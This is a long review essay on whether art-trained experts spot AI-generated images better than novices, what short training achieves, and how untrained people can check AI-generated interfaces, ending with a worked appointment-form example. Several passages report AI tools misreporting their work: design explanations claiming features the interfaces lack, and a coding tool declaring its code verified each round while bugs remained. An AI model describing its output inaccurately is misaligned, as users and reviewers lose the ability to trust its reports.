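The experts found and explained a real fault in one human painting but wrongly attributed the painting to AI. It showed a moonlit bedroom in which the latch in the window's shadow did not line up with the latch on the window.

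Ha and colleagues then asked the experts how they would identify the six AI images that had most often fooled the other professionals. In a sketch, the experts found lines that mixed the qualities of pencil and charcoal, though an artist normally uses only one. A painting with messy brushwork had a perfectly round moon. They also noticed mismatched light in a figure's two eyes and hair that floated behind a neck. An imitation watercolour had white quills over a dark area, but watercolour is transparent, so painters get their whites by leaving the paper bare.

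These reasons are specific, and some might help a learner. But the experts knew that all six images were AI-generated when they looked for evidence, and Ha and colleagues don't describe asking them to search a matching set of human pictures. The bedroom window suggests that they would have found apparent evidence of AI in those too. As with the swapped photographs, a detailed reason given after the answer proves little. A better test would be to teach the reasons to new viewers, then have them judge unfamiliar pictures made by people and by AI.

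### The gap on newer generators

In a more recent experiment, art education gave no consistent advantage. In March 2025, Huang, Shen and Gan showed 356 people six human paintings, each beside a counterpart they had made with Stable Diffusion 3.5 (*Judging AI-generated paintings*, 2026). People identified the AI-generated picture 54.9% of the time. Of three groups with different amounts of art education, only the one with some art background did clearly better than chance.

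On two of the six pairs, 60% and 67% of people mistook the human painting for the machine's. They saw a difference between the paintings but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as most viewers of Noll's imitation Mondrian did.

The test used only six pairs, so the overall score depends heavily on which paintings the researchers chose. One was Grant Wood's *American Gothic*, which some participants may have recognised. Huang and colleagues also asked people to rank four kinds of detail by how early they had used them. Participants commonly ranked faces and hands near the top and backgrounds at the bottom, and the groups did not clearly differ in what they ranked first or last. These rankings therefore do not explain why one group did better.

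*Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* also found that visual professionals told AI-generated images from human-made ones more accurately than other people did. However, the AI-generated images came from an early stage of the technology.

The change from a 16-point gap between artists and crowdworkers in 2024 to no consistent advantage in March 2025 may not mean that the gap is shrinking, because the studies tested different groups and used different AI images. The 2024 study tested working artists, while the 2025 study tested people with some art education. Huang and colleagues selected their images from several candidates, which should make them harder for everyone to identify, whereas Ha and colleagues seem to have used the generators' output with little selection.

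Training may therefore still help with some images, but these results are no reason to expect a 16-point lead. None of the comparisons covers the generators people use in late 2026.

The choice of images matters as much for ordinary viewers, so a single figure for how well they spot AI images means little without a description of the images used. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) chose difficult Midjourney images and mixed them with real photographs, and 165 people averaged 54%. By contrast, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) gives a human average of 85% for portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3.

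### What a short training session can do

Researchers have also tried to teach the skill, mostly with faces. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) had 184 people judge 32 portraits, half of them real. Midway, 95 people were trained, while the other 89 could take a five-minute coffee break. The training taught people to examine a face region by region, from the ears to the hair, and showed them common defects, such as unnaturally smooth skin, mismatched earrings and glasses that merge into the face.

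The trained group's accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.1%, while the other group's stayed at about 68%. Training made people much more likely to call any face AI-generated. They caught 79% of the AI faces, up from 57%, but also mistook 37% of the real faces for AI, up from 22%. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.9 before training and 1.1 after it, a small improvement in telling the faces apart.

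Most of the improvement came from faces made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator. People caught only 25% of these before training, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and 63% afterwards. Before training, they already caught 89% of the faces made by a diffusion model, a newer type. Each half of the test contained only four faces of each type, so the difference may reflect those particular faces.

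*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary viewers with super-recognisers, who score exceptionally well on face recognition tests. In about five minutes of training, people were shown defects in a few GAN-generated faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, then judged ten practice faces and were told after each whether they were right. Some people then judged new faces one at a time, and others picked the AI face from a pair.

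| | d′ without training | d′ with training |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, single faces | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary viewers, single faces | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers, pairs | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary viewers, pairs | −0.32 | −0.09 |

A negative d′ means that people judged AI faces to be real more often than they did real faces. One explanation is that GANs produce unusually average faces, which seem familiar. When ordinary viewers saw one face at a time, training raised the share of AI faces they caught from 31% to 51%. This corrected their bias towards judging AI faces real, but they still did no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart.

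Gray and colleagues tested different people with and without training, so they did not measure how any one person's score changed. They also did not retest anyone later, although they mention another training method whose effect lasted at least 20 days.

Training in spotting defects helped super-recognisers about as much as it helped ordinary viewers. It should have helped them less if they already relied on defects. Gray and colleagues therefore think super-recognisers respond to something else in a face, and cite earlier work in which these viewers were less easily misled by how familiar a face seemed. This looks like a tacit skill, but the researchers had selected these people for their ability, so the result is not evidence of what practice can teach.

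### Why named cues lose their value

A page of instructions helped novices far more when they were looking at chicks, but chicks stay the same from year to year, while image generators change. Suppose that a generator malforms the hands in 40 of every 100 pictures, and human artists do so in 2 of every 100. Given 100 of each, a viewer who flags every malformed hand will catch 40 AI pictures and wrongly flag 2 human ones.

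Then a new version of the image generator draws malformed hands in only 4 pictures out of 100. She now catches 4 AI-generated pictures for every 2 mistakes. If she also treats well-drawn hands as a sign of a human artist, she will confidently judge the other 96 to be human-made.

Teaching people a cue may make it stop working sooner. Rehman and colleagues note that developers could use the same training material to improve their generators, and they expect their guidelines to need updating. Gray and colleagues describe a similar problem with morphed photographs, which blend several people's faces into one. Training helped people spot morphs that still had blurred hair and jawlines, but it failed in another experiment, where researchers had removed those defects and taught subtler signs, such as smooth skin.

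Artists' training might stay useful longer than any list of cues, because it does not depend on one defect. Ha and colleagues expected artists' knowledge to remain effective as generators evolved, but their results give some reason to doubt this. The 13 experts caught 87 to 96% of the images from four of the generators, but only 65% of those from Adobe Firefly, the newest. Ha and colleagues suggest that the experts had grown too used to the popular generators. The 65% figure is unreliable, since 13 people judging 20 images each would have seen only about 27 from Firefly.

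Super-recognisers' unexplained skill also seems to work less well on newer generators. Without training, they beat chance on faces from the generator StyleGAN2 in an earlier study, but not on faces from its successor, StyleGAN3, in a later one. The two studies used different pictures, so the change of generator may not be the only reason for the drop. *Can You Trust What You See?* describes another study in which people's detection rates fell substantially for more advanced generators.

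Programs that detect AI art learn from examples, not from a list of named cues, and they have the same weakness. According to *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026), a detector can seem reliable on images from familiar generators but miss a substantial fraction of images from a newer one.

Newer images are not always harder, though. People averaged 85% on the ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits, and those in their twenties did best, at 88.5%. Perhaps they see more AI images and so stay familiar with the latest ones, a possibility that *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) set out to examine. But exposure alone may teach little, because people scrolling past a picture seldom learn whether they guessed its origin correctly.

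Defects become outdated as signs that a machine made an image, but a six-fingered hand on a poster will still be wrong, whoever drew it. White paint over dark will remain impossible in pure watercolour, although a painter who adds highlights in opaque white will also break that rule. A list of faults therefore stays useful for longer to someone checking work than to someone trying to identify machine-made images. As generators improve, the checker will find fewer of the listed faults, but may still miss any that nobody thought to list.

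### Attractive images and useful ones

An AI-generated image can have perfect hands and still be useless for its purpose. Canossa, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Creativity*, asked whether people with visual training get better results from an image generator. They recruited 25 students from a design college and a technical university and surveyed their knowledge of AI, their practice in writing prompts, and their visual literacy, meaning their experience and knowledge of composing images.

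Each student had 30 minutes with Midjourney to make a picture of a brutalist medieval castle in disarray, a task that a commercial studio uses in job interviews. Three artists from the studio then rated each picture from 1 to 5 for visual appeal and, separately, for how well it fulfilled the brief, without knowing who had made it.

Students with higher visual literacy made pictures that fulfilled the brief better (p = 0.009) but were no more appealing (p = 0.80). Knowledge of AI and practice with prompts made no clear difference to either score.

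This evidence is weak. The simple correlation between visual literacy and fulfilling the brief was .35, which could easily arise by chance among 25 people. The link became clear only when the researchers controlled for the other two kinds of literacy, and it was one of nine links they tested. A study this small could also have missed a real effect on appeal.

Canossa and colleagues suggest that appeal did not depend on training because generators have learned from attractive pictures and produce them for everyone. If Midjourney did put everyone on the same level, the artists did not rate that level highly. They gave the pictures an average of 2.45 for appeal, lower than the 2.94 they gave for fulfilling the brief.

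Canossa, Toender and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Hand*, analysed how the same students worked. Visually literate students used more adjectives in their prompts and referred more often to art movements and media. They also tended to add their own ideas to the brief, while students who knew more about AI followed its wording closely. Yet the visually literate students fulfilled the brief better. Perhaps the artists wanted an interpretation of the castle and found a literal answer incomplete.

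The students who knew about AI looked for Midjourney's errors. The visually literate students were more often frustrated because they could not get the picture they had in mind. These observations come from close study of only six students, and nobody counted how many errors either group found.

Each student submitted only the picture they thought best, so the artists were judging the student's choice as well as the prompts. The visually literate students may have generated castles no better than anyone else's, but chosen better which one to submit. If the artists had rated every picture the students generated, the researchers could have separated skill at prompting from skill at choosing.

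## AI-generated interfaces: what an untrained reviewer can and cannot check

When the students in the Midjourney study chose their best castle, they could see everything the artists would later judge. A screenshot of an interface doesn't show how it behaves. A booking form can look fine but lose everything a patient has typed when she presses the back button. People who generate interfaces from a written request often have no design training, and they have to check both how the result looks and what it does.

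### Novices, specialists and telephone specialists

The best measurement of what training adds to such checks long predates AI-generated screens. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) gave people a printed transcript of a call to a bank's automated telephone system. The caller tries to move $1,000 between two accounts, but hears that the function is not available to them only after entering both accounts, typing the amount in cents and confirming the transfer. Nielsen asked people to list anything that broke accepted principles of interface design, such as "prevent errors" and "speak the user's language".

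The novices were 31 computer science students with no formal knowledge of interface design. Nielsen compared them with 19 usability specialists and with 14 specialists who also had experience with telephone systems. His final list contained 16 problems.

| Average share of people who found the problem | Novices | Usability specialists | Specialists who also knew telephone systems |
|---|---|---|---|
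| All 16 problems | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| The 8 major problems | 29% | 46% | 61% |
| The 8 minor problems | 15% | 36% | 59% |
| Error message comes far too late | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Caller must press # even where it is unnecessary | 3% | 32% | 71% |
| Error message suggests no remedy | 6% | 11% | 21% |

More than half of the novices found each of the three worst problems, and Nielsen thought that fixing those three would improve the system tremendously. But only one of the 31 novices noticed that the system required an unnecessary press of the # key, which a caller could easily forget. Much of the telephone specialists' lead over the other specialists came from five problems that matter mostly in spoken systems. The telephone specialists knew this kind of interface better but were not necessarily better at judging interfaces in general.

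Adding more novices helped less than one might expect because they kept finding the same obvious problems. Groups of five found 51% of the problems, but would have found about 71% (1 − 0.78⁵) if each novice had found a random 22%. It took 14 novices to pass 75%, whereas three to five usability specialists found 74% to 87%.

The experiment used a transcript, so it tested people's judgement of an interface but not their visual judgement. Nielsen also counted only the problems people found, not how often they criticised features that were fine, so nobody can calculate their d′. He compiled the list of 16 problems from his own opinions and those of the people he was testing. Six of the 16 were missing from his first version, so the specialists helped to write the answers he scored them against. No test with real callers confirmed that all 16 caused trouble.

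### Why two specialists produce different lists

Trained reviewers miss many problems too. In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) found in four experiments that people working alone spotted between 20% and 51% of the known problems. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators analyse the same four videotapes of people using a program. Together the evaluators reported 93 problems, of which 20% were reported by all four and 46% by only one.

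Researchers call this the evaluator effect. They usually measure it by dividing the number of problems that both evaluators found by the number that at least one of them found. If one reviewer lists ten problems and another lists eight, with four in common, they agree on 4 out of 14, or 29%. A review of eleven studies, *The evaluator effect* (2003), reports average agreement from 5% to 65% and finds the effect among both novice and experienced evaluators. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 results and found a median of 27%, or 59% when the evaluators had watched the same people use the interface.

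Such figures look as bad as the agreement between designers who chose between app screens, but two reviewers can list different problems without contradicting each other. Suppose two specialists each independently find 41% of the problems. Both will find about 17% of them (0.41 × 0.41), and at least one will find about 65%, so their agreement will be 17/65, or 26%, which is almost exactly Sauro's median. Competent people who search incompletely would produce much of the evaluator effect, although some of it may come from how researchers decide whether two descriptions refer to the same problem.

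A clean report from one specialist is therefore weak evidence that an interface is sound. A second reviewer is likely to find problems that the first missed. At the rates Nielsen measured, a second usability specialist would add about three of the 16 problems on average, and a second novice about two.

### When a tool explains its own design

Unlike Nielsen's students, the reviewer of an AI-generated interface also has an explanation of the design in a professional's vocabulary. It might describe a responsive grid, accessible contrast and tabs that work from the keyboard. In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) compared such claims with the interfaces that came with them. They gave 24 tasks to each of ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt, which produced 120 interfaces in total. Eight tasks were mainly about structure, eight about styling and eight about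 function, such as a reservation page for choosing and confirming a date and time.

The researchers extracted from each explanation every claim specific enough to check. "I will use a three-column grid" counted, but a promise to be user-friendly did not. Two evaluators scored each claim 1 if the interface fully carried it out, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it did not. The average was 0.75 overall and 0.66 for functional tasks. Imteyaz and colleagues subtract these scores from 1 and conclude that the tools failed to implement about 25% of their stated rationales overall, and 34% for functional requirements.

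The half marks make those percentages easy to misread. An interface with 20 claims scores 0.75 if 15 are complete and 5 are absent, or if 10 are complete and 10 are half done. An average of 0.75 therefore means that the tools fell short on between 25% and 50% of their claims, and that at most 25% were absent.

Before they discussed their scores, the evaluators already agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.70. Deciding whether a page has three columns is much easier than deciding whether it is better than another. Imteyaz and colleagues asked whether a tool's explanation was true of the page, not what had really led the tool to its design. Anyone who knows how to look can check an explanation against the page, whereas people's reasons for their choices can be false in ways that nobody can check.

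The evaluators also recorded whether each interface followed two design principles that its task implied but did not name, such as letting people undo a mistake. The explanations could not show this. Across the eight functional tasks, each tool had 16 chances to follow a principle.

| Functional tasks | Score for carrying out stated claims | Implied principles followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.85 | 1 of 16 |
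| ChatGPT | 0.75 | 6 of 16 |
| Bolt | 0.73 | 1 of 16 |
| Vercel v0 | 0.56 | 1 of 16 |
| Firebase Studio | 0.43 | 0 of 16 |

Claude's explanations were the most accurate, yet its interfaces followed only one of the principles. A reviewer who checked its claims would find most of them true and might approve a page with no way to undo anything. Checking the explanation can reveal where the interface doesn't match it, but it directs the reviewer's attention to what the explanation covers.

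The test's design may partly explain the low scores. The tools could not use outside code libraries, which makes working functions harder to build, and each tool made only one interface per task. The researchers also decided which principles each request implied, and some requests could reasonably be interpreted differently.

Imteyaz and colleagues warn that functional failures are the hardest for non-experts to detect, because missing error recovery, unlike a bad colour, is not visible on the page. This is an inference, since they tested no untrained reviewers and acknowledge that they did not measure how often anyone notices the mismatches.

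Nielsen's older results partly support the warning. Across six interfaces, groups of three evaluators found only 40% of the problems with missing or unclear exits, compared with at least 54% for every other principle. A single evaluator working from paper found 33% of the problems where something was missing, compared with 45% of all problems. With running systems, missing elements were slightly easier to find than other problems (30% compared with 26%). In Nielsen's explanation, someone using a real system gets stuck where the missing element should be, while someone reading a paper version just turns the page. A reviewer who looks only at screenshots is in the same position as someone working from paper.

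### Tests of untrained checkers

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how well trained and untrained people find known faults in the same AI-generated interfaces, though several come close.

For *SusBench* (2025), researchers inserted dark patterns into shopping websites. Dark patterns, such as pop-ups selling protection plans, push people towards choices they might not otherwise make. Of 29 participants, 25 believed the patterns belonged to the websites and said these resembled what they normally see there. Nobody had asked the participants to look for faults, so this does not show that they would fail as reviewers. Still, it suggests that a bad design can pass because it is familiar, as some letter strings that broke the rules did in the grammar experiments.

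Some people with no training do sense that such designs are wrong, even if they cannot explain them. In *Identifying Deceptive Patterns Across Three Age Groups* (2026), Schäfer and colleagues showed children cookie notices containing trick questions. Many of the children called the notices "fishy" or "weird", but often could not work out why someone had designed them that way.

Students did well at a different task in *Embedding Generative AI into Systems Analysis and Design Curriculum* (2025). Thirteen groups considered 130 AI-generated comments on the design of a supermarket kiosk. They accepted 92% of the comments about things like undo functions and rejected 95% of those that asked for bigger touch targets or more buttons where the kiosk already had enough. These decisions were sensible, but the students were taking a course in system design, and it is easier to recognise good advice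 about a fault than to notice the fault unaided.

Larger studies of ordinary users have measured taste. Zou (2026), in *From Perceptual Cues to Screening Judgments*, had 515 people choose a favourite from 16 AI-generated game menus, and 200 of them later rated several menus for qualities such as trustworthiness. None of the menus contained a known fault, so the study did not test whether people could notice one.

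Researchers know somewhat more about software, where people without programming experience now build whole applications by describing what they want, a practice called vibe coding. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 non-coders, novices and professional developers. All three groups recognised that the code had weaknesses, but their ability to evaluate and debug it, which they reported themselves and were not tested on, depended on experience. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 sources from outside academic publishing, found that people often skipped testing or left it to the AI. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mentions a livestreamed session in which a non-professional pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the tool.

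Repeated testing sometimes works better. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes a team of two in which a person who was not a developer did about 80% of the work. The tool reported in every round that its code was verified, but it took four rounds of testing and correction before the team considered the application nearly free of bugs. However, a developer was available throughout, and the team judged its own result. A fair comparison between beginners and experts is also missing here. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) reviews many sources about each group but reports no finding on how they differ.

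### What designers found in the files

Professional designers have at least described which faults to look for. In *FigmaEval*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eleven AI models 84 design tasks in Figma, a program in which designers draw screens that others can edit. A typical task required about nine screens. Designers who inspected the results identified four recurring failures:

- large empty areas, where the model had not fitted a picture to the screen
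- pictures covering text
- charts or progress bars that contradicted the numbers beside them
- long content squeezed into one view when it should have scrolled

To estimate how common such failures were, the researchers had three AI models score every design against 22 written criteria, then used a program to search the models' comments for typical faults. The comments mentioned excessive empty space in 70% of the designs, contradictory data or logic in 68%, poor alignment or spacing in 65%, overlapping elements in 55% and cut-off or overflowing content in 54%. A single mention across all of a design's screens was enough to count. The percentages also depend on the AI models' opinions, which matched professional designers' preferences in about 77% of comparisons between two designs.

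Several of the examples need no training to understand. A rewards card lists four of eight stamps as earned but shows eight identical cups. On another screen, the buttons for the previous and next testimonial both have arrows pointing right. An untrained reviewer who checks the screens slowly should be able to catch these errors, though nobody has measured how many she would catch.

In another example, a model drew a stock chart without the thin lines that should mark the highest and lowest prices on each bar. A trader with no design training would probably notice this before a designer with no knowledge of finance. The telephone specialists had the same kind of advantage over other usability specialists.

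The AI judges agreed with designers 65.6% of the time when the judges gave only an overall score and 76.6% when they used all 22 written criteria. A checklist can evidently capture some of what designers respond to. It is unknown whether the checklist would help untrained people as much, since a page of instructions greatly helped novices looking at chicks but a slide presentation did not help students looking at mammograms.

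Some faults do not appear on the screen. In one task, a travel guide, designs by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 19.00 and 19.44 out of 26 for appearance, but 2.00 and 0.11 out of 2 for the organisation of their layers, the separate pieces that make up a Figma screen. In both designs, a heading, some language names and their progress bars looked like a single section. Claude had put them in a named group that a designer can move in one go, but DeepSeek had left them ungrouped, so a designer has to select each piece to move the section.

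This difference is not visible in the picture, even to a reviewer with a very good eye. But someone who has never studied design can check for it by opening the file, trying to drag the section somewhere else and seeing whether all of it moves, as long as she knows about this test.

Huang and colleagues have also made material that could be used to test people. They planted faults of 20 types in 846 Figma screens to create 1,485 repair tasks for training an AI model. Trained and untrained reviewers could search the same screens for faults. But planted defects may not match what people experience as a problem (*Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, 2026), so the test would also need some naturally faulty screens.

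### Reviewing an appointment form

Suppose a receptionist at a dental practice asks an AI tool for an appointment form. Many of the patients are over 70 and will book check-ups on their phones. Anyone in pain should ring instead. The tool returns a tidy page with a note that the page has good contrast, works from the keyboard and gives clear error messages.

Before reading that explanation, the receptionist should write down what the form has to do. *FlowCheck* (2026) used this method to test three AI coding systems on four applications, comparing each result with expectations written before it was generated. It found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system. A list made in advance also keeps her from judging the form only by what the explanation mentions.

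She can check the contrast by calculation. The small grey labels have the colour code #777777 and sit on white. The contrast ratio is

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. White has a luminance of 1 and this grey about 0.1845, so the ratio is 1.05 / 0.2345, or 4.48. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, require at least 4.5 for text of ordinary size, so the labels just fail. The next darker grey, #767676, gives 4.54 and passes.

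Nobody could tell those two greys apart by eye, so 4.5 is an agreed limit, not the point at which text becomes readable. Still, the receptionist doesn't need a trained eye to find the fault with a free online calculator, then use the rule to understand it and see how to fix it. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that a patient of 80 can read the labels in sunlight.

She tests for overflow by typing in the longest surname in the practice's records, doubling the text size and opening the form on a small phone. She then checks that the form works by keyboard, moving through it with the Tab key instead of the mouse. If she gets stuck in the calendar, she has found a fault, even if she doesn't know what is wrong with the code.

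Then she makes mistakes on purpose, leaving out her phone number, picking a Sunday and pressing the back button halfway through. She would discover a missing error message or a form that loses what she typed this way, the kinds of failure that Imteyaz and colleagues often found. She can ask the tool to fix each fault, but she has to repeat all the tests afterwards, because fixing the calendar may break something that worked before.

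To learn whether patients understand the form, she would need to test it with patients. She could ask five of them to book a check-up for the following Tuesday afternoon. If a problem affects one patient in three, the chance that at least one of the five will run into it is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. For a problem that affects one in ten, the chance is only 41%. She should count how many booked the right appointment rather than rely on her impression of the sessions, since even experienced evaluators who watched the same videotapes reported different problems.

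The form could pass all these tests and still be badly designed. The buttons for booking an appointment and clearing the form might be the same size and colour. The telephone number for patients in pain might be at the bottom, in grey text that meets the contrast rule. The five patients would not reveal this second fault, because they were booking check-ups and had no reason to look for the number.

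A designer might see at once that the most urgent message on the page is the least prominent. The receptionist knows better than a designer how often people with toothache try to book online, but she may not connect that with the order and visual weight of items on the page. Once someone points out the possible problem, she can test for it by asking another patient to imagine having a toothache. Knowing which test to run takes trained judgement. So does choosing the repair, because making the phone number bigger takes attention away from the booking button, and there is no formula for how much attention each should get.

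A second AI tool might suggest some of these tests if asked for a critique. However, a study reviewed in *Systematic Literature Review of Automation and Artificial Intelligence in Usability Issue Detection* (2025) found that feedback from language models did not reflect users' own needs and experiences, which this form depends on.

### Whether users should set the standard

Designers' judgement may not be what an untrained reviewer lacks. *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025) quotes a standard definition of usability as how far particular users can achieve particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a particular setting. The definition doesn't mention designers, so if patients book the right appointments without trouble, a designer who dislikes the form is expressing a preference rather than identifying a usability problem.

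Designers' preferences may not match the public's. In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) asked 194 professionals to compare websites made by ten AI tools and collected 4,075 verdicts on which site they would rather deliver to a client. They cite a 2003 paper for the claim that expert taste correlates only moderately with what appeals to ordinary users, but did not test this themselves. Their ranking measures which sites professionals would rather deliver, not which work best for the client's customers.

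The standard also depends on what the interface is for. *Usable but Conventional* (2026) found that AI-generated prototypes tended to repeat conventional patterns and were rated less interesting and enjoyable than human-designed ones. That would be a serious weakness in a game, but a conventional appointment form is probably what the dentist's patients want. Nielsen admits that specialists report minor problems that never show up in user tests, but defends reporting them because a delay of less than a second can become expensive when people use a system all day. That is a good argument for a telephone operator's screen, but it is weak for a form that a patient fills in twice a year.

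The argument for having users check a design is strong, but it applies more to what they manage to do with the design than to what they say about it. A patient booking the wrong day is evidence that something is wrong, but if a patient glances at the form and says it looks fine, that opinion counts no more than any other untrained reviewer's.

Users can complete a task even when the design is at fault. *Deception at Scale* (2025) reports that deceptive designs were common in AI-generated components for shopping sites. A shopper who buys a protection plan she didn't want has completed the purchase quickly and may feel satisfied, so a test that counts completed purchases would record a success. To find the fault, somebody has to ask what she meant to buy. A test also doesn't show whether the design works for people who weren't in it. If all five patients in a test use touchscreens, the test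 won't show that the calendar can't be used with a keyboard. The user of the layers in a Figma file is the next designer who has to edit them, so in that case a designer's response is the right one to measure.

The receptionist is a poor judge of whether her patients will understand the form. She wrote the request and knows what every field is for, so the form will seem clearer to her than to them.
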